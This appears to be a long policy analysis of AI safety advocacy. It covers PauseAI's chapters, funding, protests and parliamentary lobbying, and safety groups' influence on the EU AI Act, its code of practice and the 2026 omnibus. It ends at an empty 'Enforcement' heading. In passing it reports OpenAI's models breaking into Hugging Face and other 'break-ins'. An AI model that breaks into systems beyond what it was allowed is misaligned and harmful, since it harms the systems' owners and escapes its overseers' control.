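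The chapters vary widely. The French one has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff. German volunteers have briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag and persuaded 152 professors to sign a call for red lines. In Prague, the organisers of a protest on 31 August 2026 hoped for 500 people and got a few dozen at most, according to Lupa.cz's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon*. Some of the audience left during the badly prepared speeches, and the supporters from Brno arrived an hour late because a signalling failure delayed their train. An earlier Czech protest had drawn eight people.

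Chapters also share an online tool that lets a supporter send a politician a personalised email in under a minute. In the first federation-wide campaign, twelve chapters generated thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. Such emails may bring only modest results, since those sent by ControlAI's subscribers in Britain led directly to very few signatures.

### Money after the surge

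The British chapter, which Joseph Miller runs, costs about £100,000 a year. The global organisation had always paid for it, but after the move to a federation it could do so only until the end of June 2026. Miller had suspended a doctorate at Oxford to do the job, and when he appealed to donors after the February march, he had no funding beyond that date. The global organisation had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and its own money was due to run out in October. Da Rui and Fournes estimated that it needed at least $300,000 a year to keep the core team, and wanted about $1 million to grow as planned.

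PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose sharply as news coverage of AI surged. In mid-2026 roughly 50 people a week were applying to volunteer. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. By early October it had groups in 17 countries. A year earlier it had counted 600 members and chapters in 13 countries.

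Donors seem to have been slower. Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* on 25 November that grassroots groups had been very underfunded compared with the rest of the field, and that money would be useful within weeks. Gates used to run a grassroots group, and the organisations in the round-up wrote most of their own entries, so the piece is partly an appeal. The British chapter was still active after its June deadline and held a march in late November, but there is no public account of who has paid for it since June, or whether the global organisation has closed its own funding gap.

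The shortage matters because few people who sign up do much without help. Before the surge, Miller could count on about 20 volunteers to do more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and on perhaps 100 to come to events. Even then, Da Rui and Fournes wrote that newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 63 British politicians from more than ten parties. The signatories accused the company of breaking the safety promises it had made at the Seoul summit. TIME reported the letter and established that Google had not let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. The best-supported result of the letter is that this became public.

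A second claim of effect is more ambitious. *One year of PauseAI UK* notes that Google gave AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but there is little other evidence that it did.

Dates would help most. If Google agreed to the test before the letter came out, the letter cannot have been the cause. If AISI had asked to test Gemini 2.5 Pro early and Google had refused, then accepted the same request in the autumn, that would be good evidence for PauseAI. An AISI official who could say what changed the company's mind would be a better witness than either Google or PauseAI, since AISI gains nothing by crediting campaigners. If AISI had usually seen Google's models before release, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a lapse, and the company may simply have returned to its usual practice.

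None of this is public. Another obvious explanation is that the government complained privately, since Google often met technology ministers. Most likely, the publicity made it awkward for Google to skip the test twice in a row, and AISI would have pressed for access anyway.

### A debate in Westminster Hall

PauseAI's next event in Parliament was a small film screening in October. In *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, PauseAI told supporters that volunteers and MPs had watched a film about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed. When a reader asked how many MPs had attended, Miller replied that he believed there were two, along with one peer and four or five parliamentary staff.

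The debate in December 2025 was more substantial. It took place in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs discuss a subject without voting on it. PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped to organise it, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Miller has not given an attendance figure. He believes that Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and two independents, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, used the chapter's notes. Several of the speakers had signed the DeepMind letter.

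Lake has also signed ControlAI's statement. A critic of ControlAI's campaign found a speech on superintelligence, and if it was the one Lake gave in Westminster Hall, both PauseAI and ControlAI can claim it as a result of their lobbying.

The debate led Mohamed to ask the chapter for help with questions to ministers and to table one of its proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. PauseAI wanted companies to have a way to tell AISI about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. The 72-hour reporting amendment that MPs debated in June closely matches that proposal, and the government's own amendment in October had a similar aim. PauseAI had therefore been asking for months for something close to the eventual policy, but the government acted only after the summer's break-ins, which are the more likely cause.

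### Three days in Brussels

PauseAI calls its training conferences PauseCon. The first, in London in June 2025, trained about 60 volunteers, one of whom offered to pay for a second in Brussels. Around 80 people from 15 countries attended the Brussels conference from 21 to 23 February 2026. They spent the weekend in campaigning workshops and making placards.

On the Monday they moved to the European Parliament, where the Czech member Ondřej Kolář hosted a conference with Stuart Russell as the main speaker. Eight of the 720 members attended, along with some assistants and journalists. The members included Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, and Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through it. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes several of them agreeing about the danger. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member,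 said political momentum was building towards a moratorium.

That afternoon about 100 people demonstrated outside, around a large black box representing AI systems nobody understands. They called on the EU to open negotiations on a pause treaty, as PauseAI had announced, and to set up international monitoring of developers' computing power. Most of the demonstrators had probably come to Brussels for the training, so the turnout reflected the commitment of PauseAI's organisers much more than public opinion in Belgium.

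Da Rui and Fournes mention that Bricmont also asked for more public support, which they take as proof that politicians need a movement behind them before they can act. One polite remark is not enough to prove that. Judged by what politicians did afterwards, which is García Martínez's test, the conference achieved little. Benifei suggested that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models could go further. PauseAI's people give two versions of what he meant. In one, the code would cover AI that companies use internally, and in the other, it would restrict development beyond certain capabilities. They report no change to the code in either version.

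The training had clearer results. Within weeks, attendees founded PauseAI Belgium and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for neglecting AI risk, and the German chapter gained another full-time organiser. A software developer who had never before met anyone else worried about advanced AI quit his job after the weekend and has volunteered full time since March.

### The march past the AI companies

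On 28 February, five days after the Brussels protest, PauseAI UK and a new group called Pull the Plug led a march through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. They demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) noted that Hassabis had already said he would do so in principle. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put the crowd at 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. PauseAI called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI.

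No politician appears in the published accounts of the march. The march drew press coverage, including in MIT Technology Review, but is not known to have changed any company head's position. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development in September, but that was nearly seven months after the march, in a month of alarming news.

Afterwards the marchers sat down in small groups for a discussion that the organisers modelled on a citizens' assembly. Da Rui and Fournes claim that people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A marcher who was there denied this. The marcher said that about eight people at each table shared their worries, somebody summarised each conversation, and nobody seemed to change their mind. According to the marcher, extinction was on several tables' lists because some people there already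 believed in it, and the organisers had settled on the demand for a pause before the march began. The marcher's account is more believable because it is much more detailed and comes from someone who was considering donating to PauseAI.

### Do the protests double every seven months?

Miller told donors that attendance at PauseAI's British protests had doubled roughly every seven months. It rose from about 20 in November 2023 to about 300 in February 2026, a fifteenfold increase in 27 months, which is consistent with that rate.

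A sympathetic critic objected that about half of the February marchers had come with Pull the Plug. If only PauseAI's 150 count, the increase is seven and a half times, or 2.9 doublings, and each takes a little over nine months. The growth was also far from steady:

| London protest | People | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 20 | |
| May 2024 | About 20 | Outside the technology department |
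| February 2025 | Unusually few | Miller was busy and did far less to organise it |
| June 2025 | 40 to 75, on the critic's two estimates | Outside Google DeepMind |
| February 2026 | About 300 | Joint march, with perhaps 150 from PauseAI |
| November 2026 | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 | PauseAI UK's own march to Downing Street |

There was no growth in the first 15 of the 27 months. Miller accepted most of this. He thought 150 was too low, because many people supported both groups, and said he had never meant seven months as an exact figure. He also said that attendance always depends on how much work goes into organising a protest. If so, the curve partly reflects how many hours he and his volunteers put in, not just public concern.

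The march of 21 November 2026 came after the critic's calculation. Doubling every seven months from 300 people in February would give about 700, while the slower trend, starting from 150, would give just under 300. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reported roughly 1,000 people, more than either trend predicts. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported only "hundreds", which is consistent with both predictions. Even the higher number is weak support for a smooth exponential, since the march followed the break-ins and Coxon's resignation. The attendance figures look more like a flat line with jumps after frightening news.

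#### A million people in Westminster

PauseAI UK's more dramatic plan depends on this growth rate. Under the plan, the protests would keep doubling until a serious but survivable AI disaster made millions of people fear for their lives. PauseAI would then bring a million of them to Westminster, and the prime minister would have to open negotiations on a pause.

The critic worked out that the trend alone would produce only about 10,000 marchers by early 2029, so the disaster would have to multiply the crowd by a hundred. He gave the trend a 50% chance of continuing, a disaster of the right kind 10%, and a government response 10%, for a combined chance of 0.5%. He added that one should also consider whether such a protest would happen without PauseAI, and how much influence Britain would have over a treaty.

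Miller replied that the last two probabilities are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster that has brought a million people into the streets. He put the chance of the disaster at 30% and called the chance of a response after it "fairly high". If "fairly high" means 50%, the total rises to 7.5%. The correction is reasonable, but nobody has good grounds for any of these numbers.

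The autumn of 2026 was a mild test of how much a crisis increases turnout. After the break-ins and Coxon's warning, about 1,000 people marched, at most one and a half times what the seven-month trend predicted. A disaster that killed people would surely draw more, but a hundredfold increase is a lot to hope for. The government changed its tone nine days after the march, but the letter from AISI and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions explain that change much better than the march does.

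### Does protest help the quieter groups?

Da Rui and Fournes believe that organisations such as ControlAI need a movement behind them. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who gets an excellent briefing from an adviser and believes it, but does nothing because acting would mean a fight with a powerful industry and no voter has ever written to her about AI. After six months of letters from constituents, she could act on the same briefing. They compare her to someone choosing a restaurant for a date, who prefers the crowded one because nobody will blame them if the food is bad. In their view, a movement would give politicians similar cover by showing that many voters care about AI.

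A commenter from CeSIA agreed that the field needs outsiders as well as insiders. PauseAI had publicly rebutted the claims of a well-known French AI sceptic, which would have been difficult for an organisation like CeSIA. But the commenter doubted that politicians always wait for voters, and pointed to the American government's ban on Anthropic's Fable model, which no visible public campaign had demanded. Fournes conceded that governments can act without public pressure, but argued that a decision one official makes overnight can disappear just as quickly, while one backed by a movement is more likely to last.

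Some opponents fear that a skilled lobbyist could hijack the movement by redirecting the political will that campaigners have created, as they think happened with the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator. The result might be rules that protect the biggest AI companies from competition, or a pause that leaves China in the lead. Private negotiation is harder to hijack because fewer people take part. Another reader answered that any regulation can end up serving the industry, so the example is not an argument against protest in particular. Da Rui thinks a single precise demand offers some protection, since a company cannot easily pass off something else as a pause.

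Reputation is the more immediate problem. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence had 108,738 signatures within about a month in 2025, while PauseAI's similar statement had just over 700 after two years of campaigning. The commenter from CeSIA wondered whether people agreed with PauseAI but did not want to appear beside it. Fournes attributed the gap to money, since the institute spent $17 million in 2024, and added that scientists such as Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle. He is probably right, but he also concedes the critics' point. If being seen with protesters would reduce Bengio's influence, it may well do the same to a think tank that asks for meetings in Brussels.

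Sharing a name with PauseAI US also causes trouble for PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, publicly condemns people who work for AI companies, and one AI safety advocate complained that she had attacked him for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present. An employee of PauseAI US defended her approach, arguing that people who join these companies otherwise hear little but praise. The federation had long insisted that the American group was separate, a distinction few outsiders would notice. It eventually withdrew its endorsement, according to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

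Neither side in these exchanges presents experimental evidence on how legislators react to protest, or names a politician who refused to meet a less confrontational group because of PauseAI. So far, the visible damage has been to relations within the AI safety field.

### The alliance with Pull the Plug

Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug around the end of 2025. It campaigns against the harm AI does now and wants citizens' assemblies whose decisions would bind the government. Lurken told Transformer that both camps had good points and would need to work together to have any effect. PauseAI's alliance with Pull the Plug doubled the size of a march and made it harder to dismiss protesters as people with one strange obsession.

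It also diluted the message. The marcher who disputed the story about the assembly noticed that PauseAI's own speaker did not mention extinction. Miller's strategy is to present job losses, autonomous weapons and extinction as points on one scale, so that people who worry about job losses can come to worry about extinction. It is unclear whether many do. A director of the Australian chapter estimated that half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. When Miller handed out leaflets in Brixton in the autumn, passers-by talked about schoolchildren's minds and sloppy office work, and those who mentioned "killing everyone" were mostly young.

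The bigger difference is over tactics. PauseAI took no part in the September 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but expressed great respect for the strikers. By October 2026 Fournes was calling direct action "extremely counterproductive", because it would let the companies portray the whole movement as criminals. Pull the Plug's members interrupt industry dinners and conferences. One interruption got 153,000 likes on Instagram and a mention in the Washington Post, more attention than most marches get. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

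Violence elsewhere has made PauseAI more cautious. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A critic of the movement said in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden, thinks more people may turn to violence if governments ignore demands for accountability, and that a peaceful movement that gets results would make violence less likely.

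PauseAI has a rule against allying with groups whose tactics undermine its long-term aims. On Fournes's view of direct action, that rule ought to exclude Pull the Plug, but outsiders may not distinguish between the two groups. After the February march, Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) urged readers to find groups that organise nonviolent direct action, and listed Pull the Plug and PauseAI one after the other. In the autumn the two groups marched separately in London. PauseAI UK's placards on 21 November were about extinction and the companies' plans to build human-level AI. Two weeks later Pull the Plug marched against new data centres.

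## Brussels: influencing the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 demanded little of the makers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Office can now question OpenAI and Anthropic because of duties that others added later. Safety groups were among the many who asked for these duties early and helped work out the details, while companies with much better access to policymakers opposed them.

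### Where outsiders can act

Before drafting a law, the Commission invites comments from anyone. Wording is easiest to change at this stage because no commissioner has had to defend it yet. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that has also funded PauseAI, commented on the Commission's early ideas and published an open letter from European AI researchers before the draft appeared, according to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*.

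The Parliament and the Council then amend the draft separately. In the Parliament, an advocacy group with a well-drafted clause needs only one willing member to table it as an amendment. In the Council, the country that holds the six-month presidency writes the compromise texts, and an advocacy group has to persuade ministries in several capitals.

Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends. Outsiders can request the drafts under the EU's rules on public access to documents, but a reply can take weeks. Many therefore rely on leaks, and a personal contact on either negotiating team is more useful at this stage than a good paper.

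Once the law has passed, technical rules such as standards, guidelines and codes of practice still have to be written. Few journalists follow this work. A handful of experts can achieve a lot here if they have months to spare.

### A gap in the draft

The Commission's draft regulated AI according to its purpose. It set strict requirements for software that sorted job applications, but not for spam filters. A model that could be used for many tasks had no particular purpose, so the draft effectively exempted its developers from several requirements, as the Mozilla Foundation later pointed out.

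In March 2022, the Future of Life Institute published *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), which put general-purpose systems first among its ten subjects. Two months later, the institute proposed draft articles for the law. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) defined these systems by their ability to do several different tasks. A system that only spots skin cancer or only finds potholes has one purpose, but a system that can do both has two, and probably many more that nobody intended.

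FLI's main argument was commercial. Hundreds of products were built on a few large models, mostly American, so one flaw could spread to all of them. If the Act exempted the developers, a small European company that built a product on such a model would have to make it comply without being able to look inside the model. FLI borrowed this point from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. It was a shrewd choice because it presented the regulation of American companies as a relief for European ones. FLI did not mention extinction, and its examples of harm were anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told somebody to commit suicide.

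Slovenia had already added an article on general-purpose AI while it held the Council presidency in 2021, and Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, had proposed a similar definition. In October 2022 ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, made the same case in a letter that FLI published, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

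The Council adopted its position in late 2022. It extended some of the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). ChatGPT had come out only days earlier, so the 27 governments must have accepted the principle of regulating general-purpose systems before chatbots made the need obvious. This is the best sign that the early advocacy had some effect, though FLI can claim only a share of the credit.

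ChatGPT then made a technical question political. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted much more detailed duties, which would have required developers to identify risks and to test and document their models (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the November paper

The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe in 2023 to meet the people negotiating the Act. Sundar Pichai of Google met three commissioners in one day. But Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that two much smaller European companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had the decisive influence.

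Mistral had 22 employees. Just over two months after its founding in April 2023, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department responsible for the Act. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022 and had then called for more regulation of AI. The French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder later wrote that, for the first time, he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next.

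Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November, and its founder attended the cabinet's summer retreat. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate the uses of AI but not the models, and the German government took the same position.

On 10 November the trilogue reached a deadlock (Verfassungsblog, *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, 2023). Eight days later France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). The three governments wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, which the paper called "mandatory self-regulation" (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). The law would then have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it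 (Fortune, 2023).

The lobbying clearly mattered, but these governments were easy to persuade. They wanted a national champion that could compete with the Americans, and in April 2023 officials in Germany's economy ministry had already recommended making the ministry more visible in AI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha gave the governments a respectable reason for a position they were inclined to take. FLI had tried to answer the competitiveness argument in July, but it did not convince the three governments. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) argued that computing power, data and talent would decide the future of European AI, not regulation.

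### What passed

After 36 hours of negotiation in December 2023, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on two levels of duties for makers of general-purpose models. All of them have to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk", also have to test them, assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was then the only model above that threshold. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

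Mistral's chief executive called the result perfectly manageable, and Corporate Europe Observatory treats it as a victory for the industry. It was a victory compared with the Parliament's text, because the negotiators removed most of the binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights. But the remaining duties are law and the Commission can fine companies that break them, so the industry did worse than it would have under the November paper.

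FLI's requests from May 2022 had a similarly mixed fate:

| What FLI asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI | Yes |
| Safety information for companies that build on a model | Yes, for nearly all models |
| Assess foreseeable misuse and watch for new risks | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk AI as far as possible | No, a separate and lighter set of duties |
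| Entry in a public EU database | No, though makers of the most powerful models must notify the Commission |
| Certification with the involvement of an independent body | No, developers may test their own models |

FLI got what many others were also asking for. The proposal for certification, which would have cost developers the most, failed. The argument about outside testing resumed when experts began drafting the code of practice.

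### Writing the code

The code explains in detail how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write that a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show that its own methods work equally well. Paul Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works on EU policy at The Future Society.

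Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code from September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants could comment. The experts published drafts in November, December and March. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and finished on 10 July.

This stage suited safety groups better than any before it, partly because people from the field helped write the code. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups on safety, and Daniel Privitera, who founded the KIRA Center in Berlin, was a vice-chair. SaferAI had published its own framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. Its founder, Campos, says in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that the code has since largely improved on it. FLI's Risto Uuk wrote a fortnightly newsletter on the Act, and FLI runs the website where many people look up the Act's text. Jimmy Farrell followed the drafting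 for Pour Demain, which works in both Brussels and Switzerland. CeSIA sent recommendations.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that the developers of AI models attended special workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list. The other 350 or so organisations sat in large online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and vote for the best ones. They could not speak or write comments, only react with emojis. The head of a European writers' association wrote down every name she saw on the screen to look for allies later.

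The Commission held one workshop for civil society, after the third draft, and told attendees that only minor changes were still possible. Google nevertheless complained that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. That was true of the big meetings, where nobody could say much. Farrell thought the arrangement was a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

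The companies' strongest leverage was that they might not sign the code. Some officials judged its success by whether American companies signed, so a refusal would embarrass them. Meta announced in February 2025, before the code was finished, that it would not sign. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, a few leading American companies met privately with the Commission towards the end of the process and saw the latest version when the other participants could not. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest. Other groups stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, though one representative worried that they were helping to rubber-stamp it.

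### Who tests the models

The dispute over outside testing is unusually well documented because Germany's lobby register publishes the papers that companies send to ministries. On 17 February 2025, Google sent the German finance ministry a two-page summary of its objections, according to the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025). In the *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google objected that compulsory third-party assessments could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

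The third draft followed on 11 March. It still required outside assessment, but with conditions that disappointed several groups. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, complained of a retreat from third-party evaluation as the default. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) objected that outside assessors would look only at the risks the developer had identified. On 20 March, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) called for the code to make independent assessment compulsory before release.

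Microsoft, by contrast, wanted the code to encourage outside assessment only if three conditions applied together: the model posed more risk than existing ones, the developer lacked the expertise to assess it, and a qualified assessor was available. It pointed out that the Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, that the science of evaluation is young, and that few outsiders are qualified. Its paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, went to the German economy ministry on 8 April, as the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) shows.

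The final code requires independent outside evaluation of the most powerful models unless the developer shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. These exemptions resemble two of Microsoft's three conditions. The code omits the third, which would have exempted developers with enough experts of their own. That exemption would have made the rule ineffective, since every leading developer would say it qualified.

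Microsoft lost the main point, and the safety groups got a rule with a sizeable loophole. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, also welcomed the requirement. Microsoft asked the drafters to move "harmful manipulation" to the list of optional risks, but they kept it on the compulsory list, and CeSIA now helps the AI Office test for it. Google and Microsoft both signed the code. Google complained about steps that slow approvals when it signed, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

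#### The risk that became optional

The companies had more success on discrimination. The second draft of the code required developers to look for large-scale illegal discrimination as one of the systemic risks. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for this to become optional, and in the third draft it was.

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including some who had negotiated the Act, protested to the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they argued that the Act uses capabilities to decide which models need extra checks, but that the code's drafters had mistakenly also used them to decide which dangers were worth checking for. The protest did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list.

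The drafters may have removed discrimination because it often depends on how a bank or an employer uses a model, and the Act has separate rules for that. But the same argument applies to manipulation, which they kept. Rights groups had fewer allies among the drafters than safety groups did, which probably explains part of the difference.

### When a demand appears in the final text

Advocacy groups often present a recommendation next to the matching sentence in a law. The match is weak evidence of influence, because groups make many recommendations and some would be adopted anyway. FLI's March 2022 paper, for example, covered ten subjects. A list of failed recommendations would make the successful ones easier to judge, but few organisations publish one.

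The order of events matters more, because a group cannot have caused a provision that was already in an earlier draft, though it may have helped to protect it. When Soder and Oueslati wrote their paper, the drafts already provided for outside testing, and the companies wanted to make it optional. The paper may have encouraged the drafters to keep the provision, but a provision's survival does not show who protected it.

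CeSIA says that the code repeats some of its recommendations word for word, but other groups may have asked for the same wording. About 1,000 people could comment on the code, and allied groups share drafts, so a sentence in the code can match several submissions. Google and Microsoft's identical request shows that they coordinated, and if the drafters acted on it, nobody can say which company persuaded them. CeSIA could make its claim much stronger by publishing its submission, with the date, beside the drafts of the code from before and after.

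A group's influence is clearest when few others made the same demand, powerful people opposed it, and it appeared in the text soon after the group asked for it. None of the safety groups' successes in Brussels clearly meets all these conditions. The companies' success on discrimination comes closer, because the drafters changed the text in the direction the companies wanted, despite objections from rights groups.

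### Money and staff

Organisations that lobby the EU report their own finances in its Transparency Register. Companies estimate what they spend on lobbying the EU, while non-commercial groups declare their whole budget, including money for work unrelated to Brussels. Comparing the two figures directly therefore overstates how much a non-profit spends on lobbying relative to a company.

| | People | Money |
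|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | 890 full-time equivalents | €151 million a year |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | No figure | More than €35 million in 2025 |
| FLI | No figure | $17 million in 2024, for all its work worldwide |
| Pour Demain | Four or five on AI, in Brussels and Switzerland | No figure |
| CeSIA | Seven, for all its work | No figure |

The total for the five American companies comes from *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinationals. The figures for the safety groups come from outside the register, because their public accounts do not separate what they spend on Brussels. If FLI, The Future Society and SaferAI each had ten people working on EU policy, which is probably an overestimate, they would have about 42 together with Pour Demain and CeSIA. The industry would still have about twenty times as many.

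The companies also get more meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. It had reported 86% that November, before the year was over. Among members of the Parliament, the share was 66%, up from 56% in the years before, according to its *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023).

Spending does not predict influence very well, though. Mistral had hardly any money for lobbying in 2023 but did more to weaken the Act than companies that spent millions, because its lobbyist knew the French president. Safety groups have had similar connections only in the drafting of the code, where people from their field wrote the drafts.

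### The digital omnibus

The Commission reopened the Act on 19 November 2025 with the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July.

The AI Omnibus deal mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, according to Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. Industry had asked for more. The Parliament wanted to remove AI in machinery, toys and medical devices from the Act, and the dispute almost prevented a deal.

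The negotiators agreed to remove machinery from the rules that apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to write replacement rules into a separate law on machines. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. Neither the driver nor the safety representative can find out why, because the vehicle kept no record.

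Rights groups did win back some safeguards. Companies must still register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, and can use sensitive personal data to correct bias only where strictly necessary, according to De Smedt's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). The negotiators also banned AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, which the Commission had not proposed. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, had produced millions of sexual deepfakes the previous winter, and the scandal persuaded the Parliament and the governments to act. The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

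Safety groups lost very little in the part of the Act they care about most. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule and the AI Office gained powers, even though the American government had urged the Commission in April 2025 to pause the Act and several companies would have welcomed a delay. The main excuse for postponing the high-risk rules was that the standards were late. That excuse did not apply to the model duties, because the code had been ready for months. By helping to finish the code, safety groups may have done more to protect these duties than by lobbying over the omnibus. This would be very difficult to prove, and the Commission had its own reasons to defend rules that it had just persuaded most of the leading companies to accept.

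### Serving industry, or crowding out others

Critics suspect the safety groups of doing the industry's work. The suspicion has some basis, since the Future of Life Institute states on its website about the Act that it works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions. Strict duties could also favour the richest developers, and ControlAI faced this suspicion too.

The record in Brussels mostly contradicts this. FLI asked for independent certification of AI developers' systems, and Oueslati of The Future Society asked for compulsory outside testing. Google and Microsoft lobbied against such testing. Uuk told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission's attempts to be friendly to business were "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". The most expensive duties apply only to the most powerful models, so most small developers do not face them.

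A second complaint, that fear of future catastrophes takes attention away from people whom AI harms today, is unconvincing in the case of the Act. FLI and the digital rights groups campaigned together in 2022 for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute led more than 50 signatories of a brief that made the same demand. Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of talk about extinction, was one of the brief's lead authors. Duties on model developers suited both camps because biased and dangerous models both start with the developer.

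The complaint is stronger when applied to the code. Developers have to look for nuclear risks and loss of control, while checking for discrimination and harm to democracy became optional. The companies asked for the change on discrimination, and no safety group is known to have done so. But if the Commission thought companies would refuse to sign a code with too many obligations, each one it kept made it harder to keep another. Safety groups could have done more to prevent this by defending the discrimination clause as loudly as they defended outside testing. The omnibus had a similar result, as it kept the duties on model developers but delayed the protections for workers and job applicants by at least 16 months.

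### Enforcement

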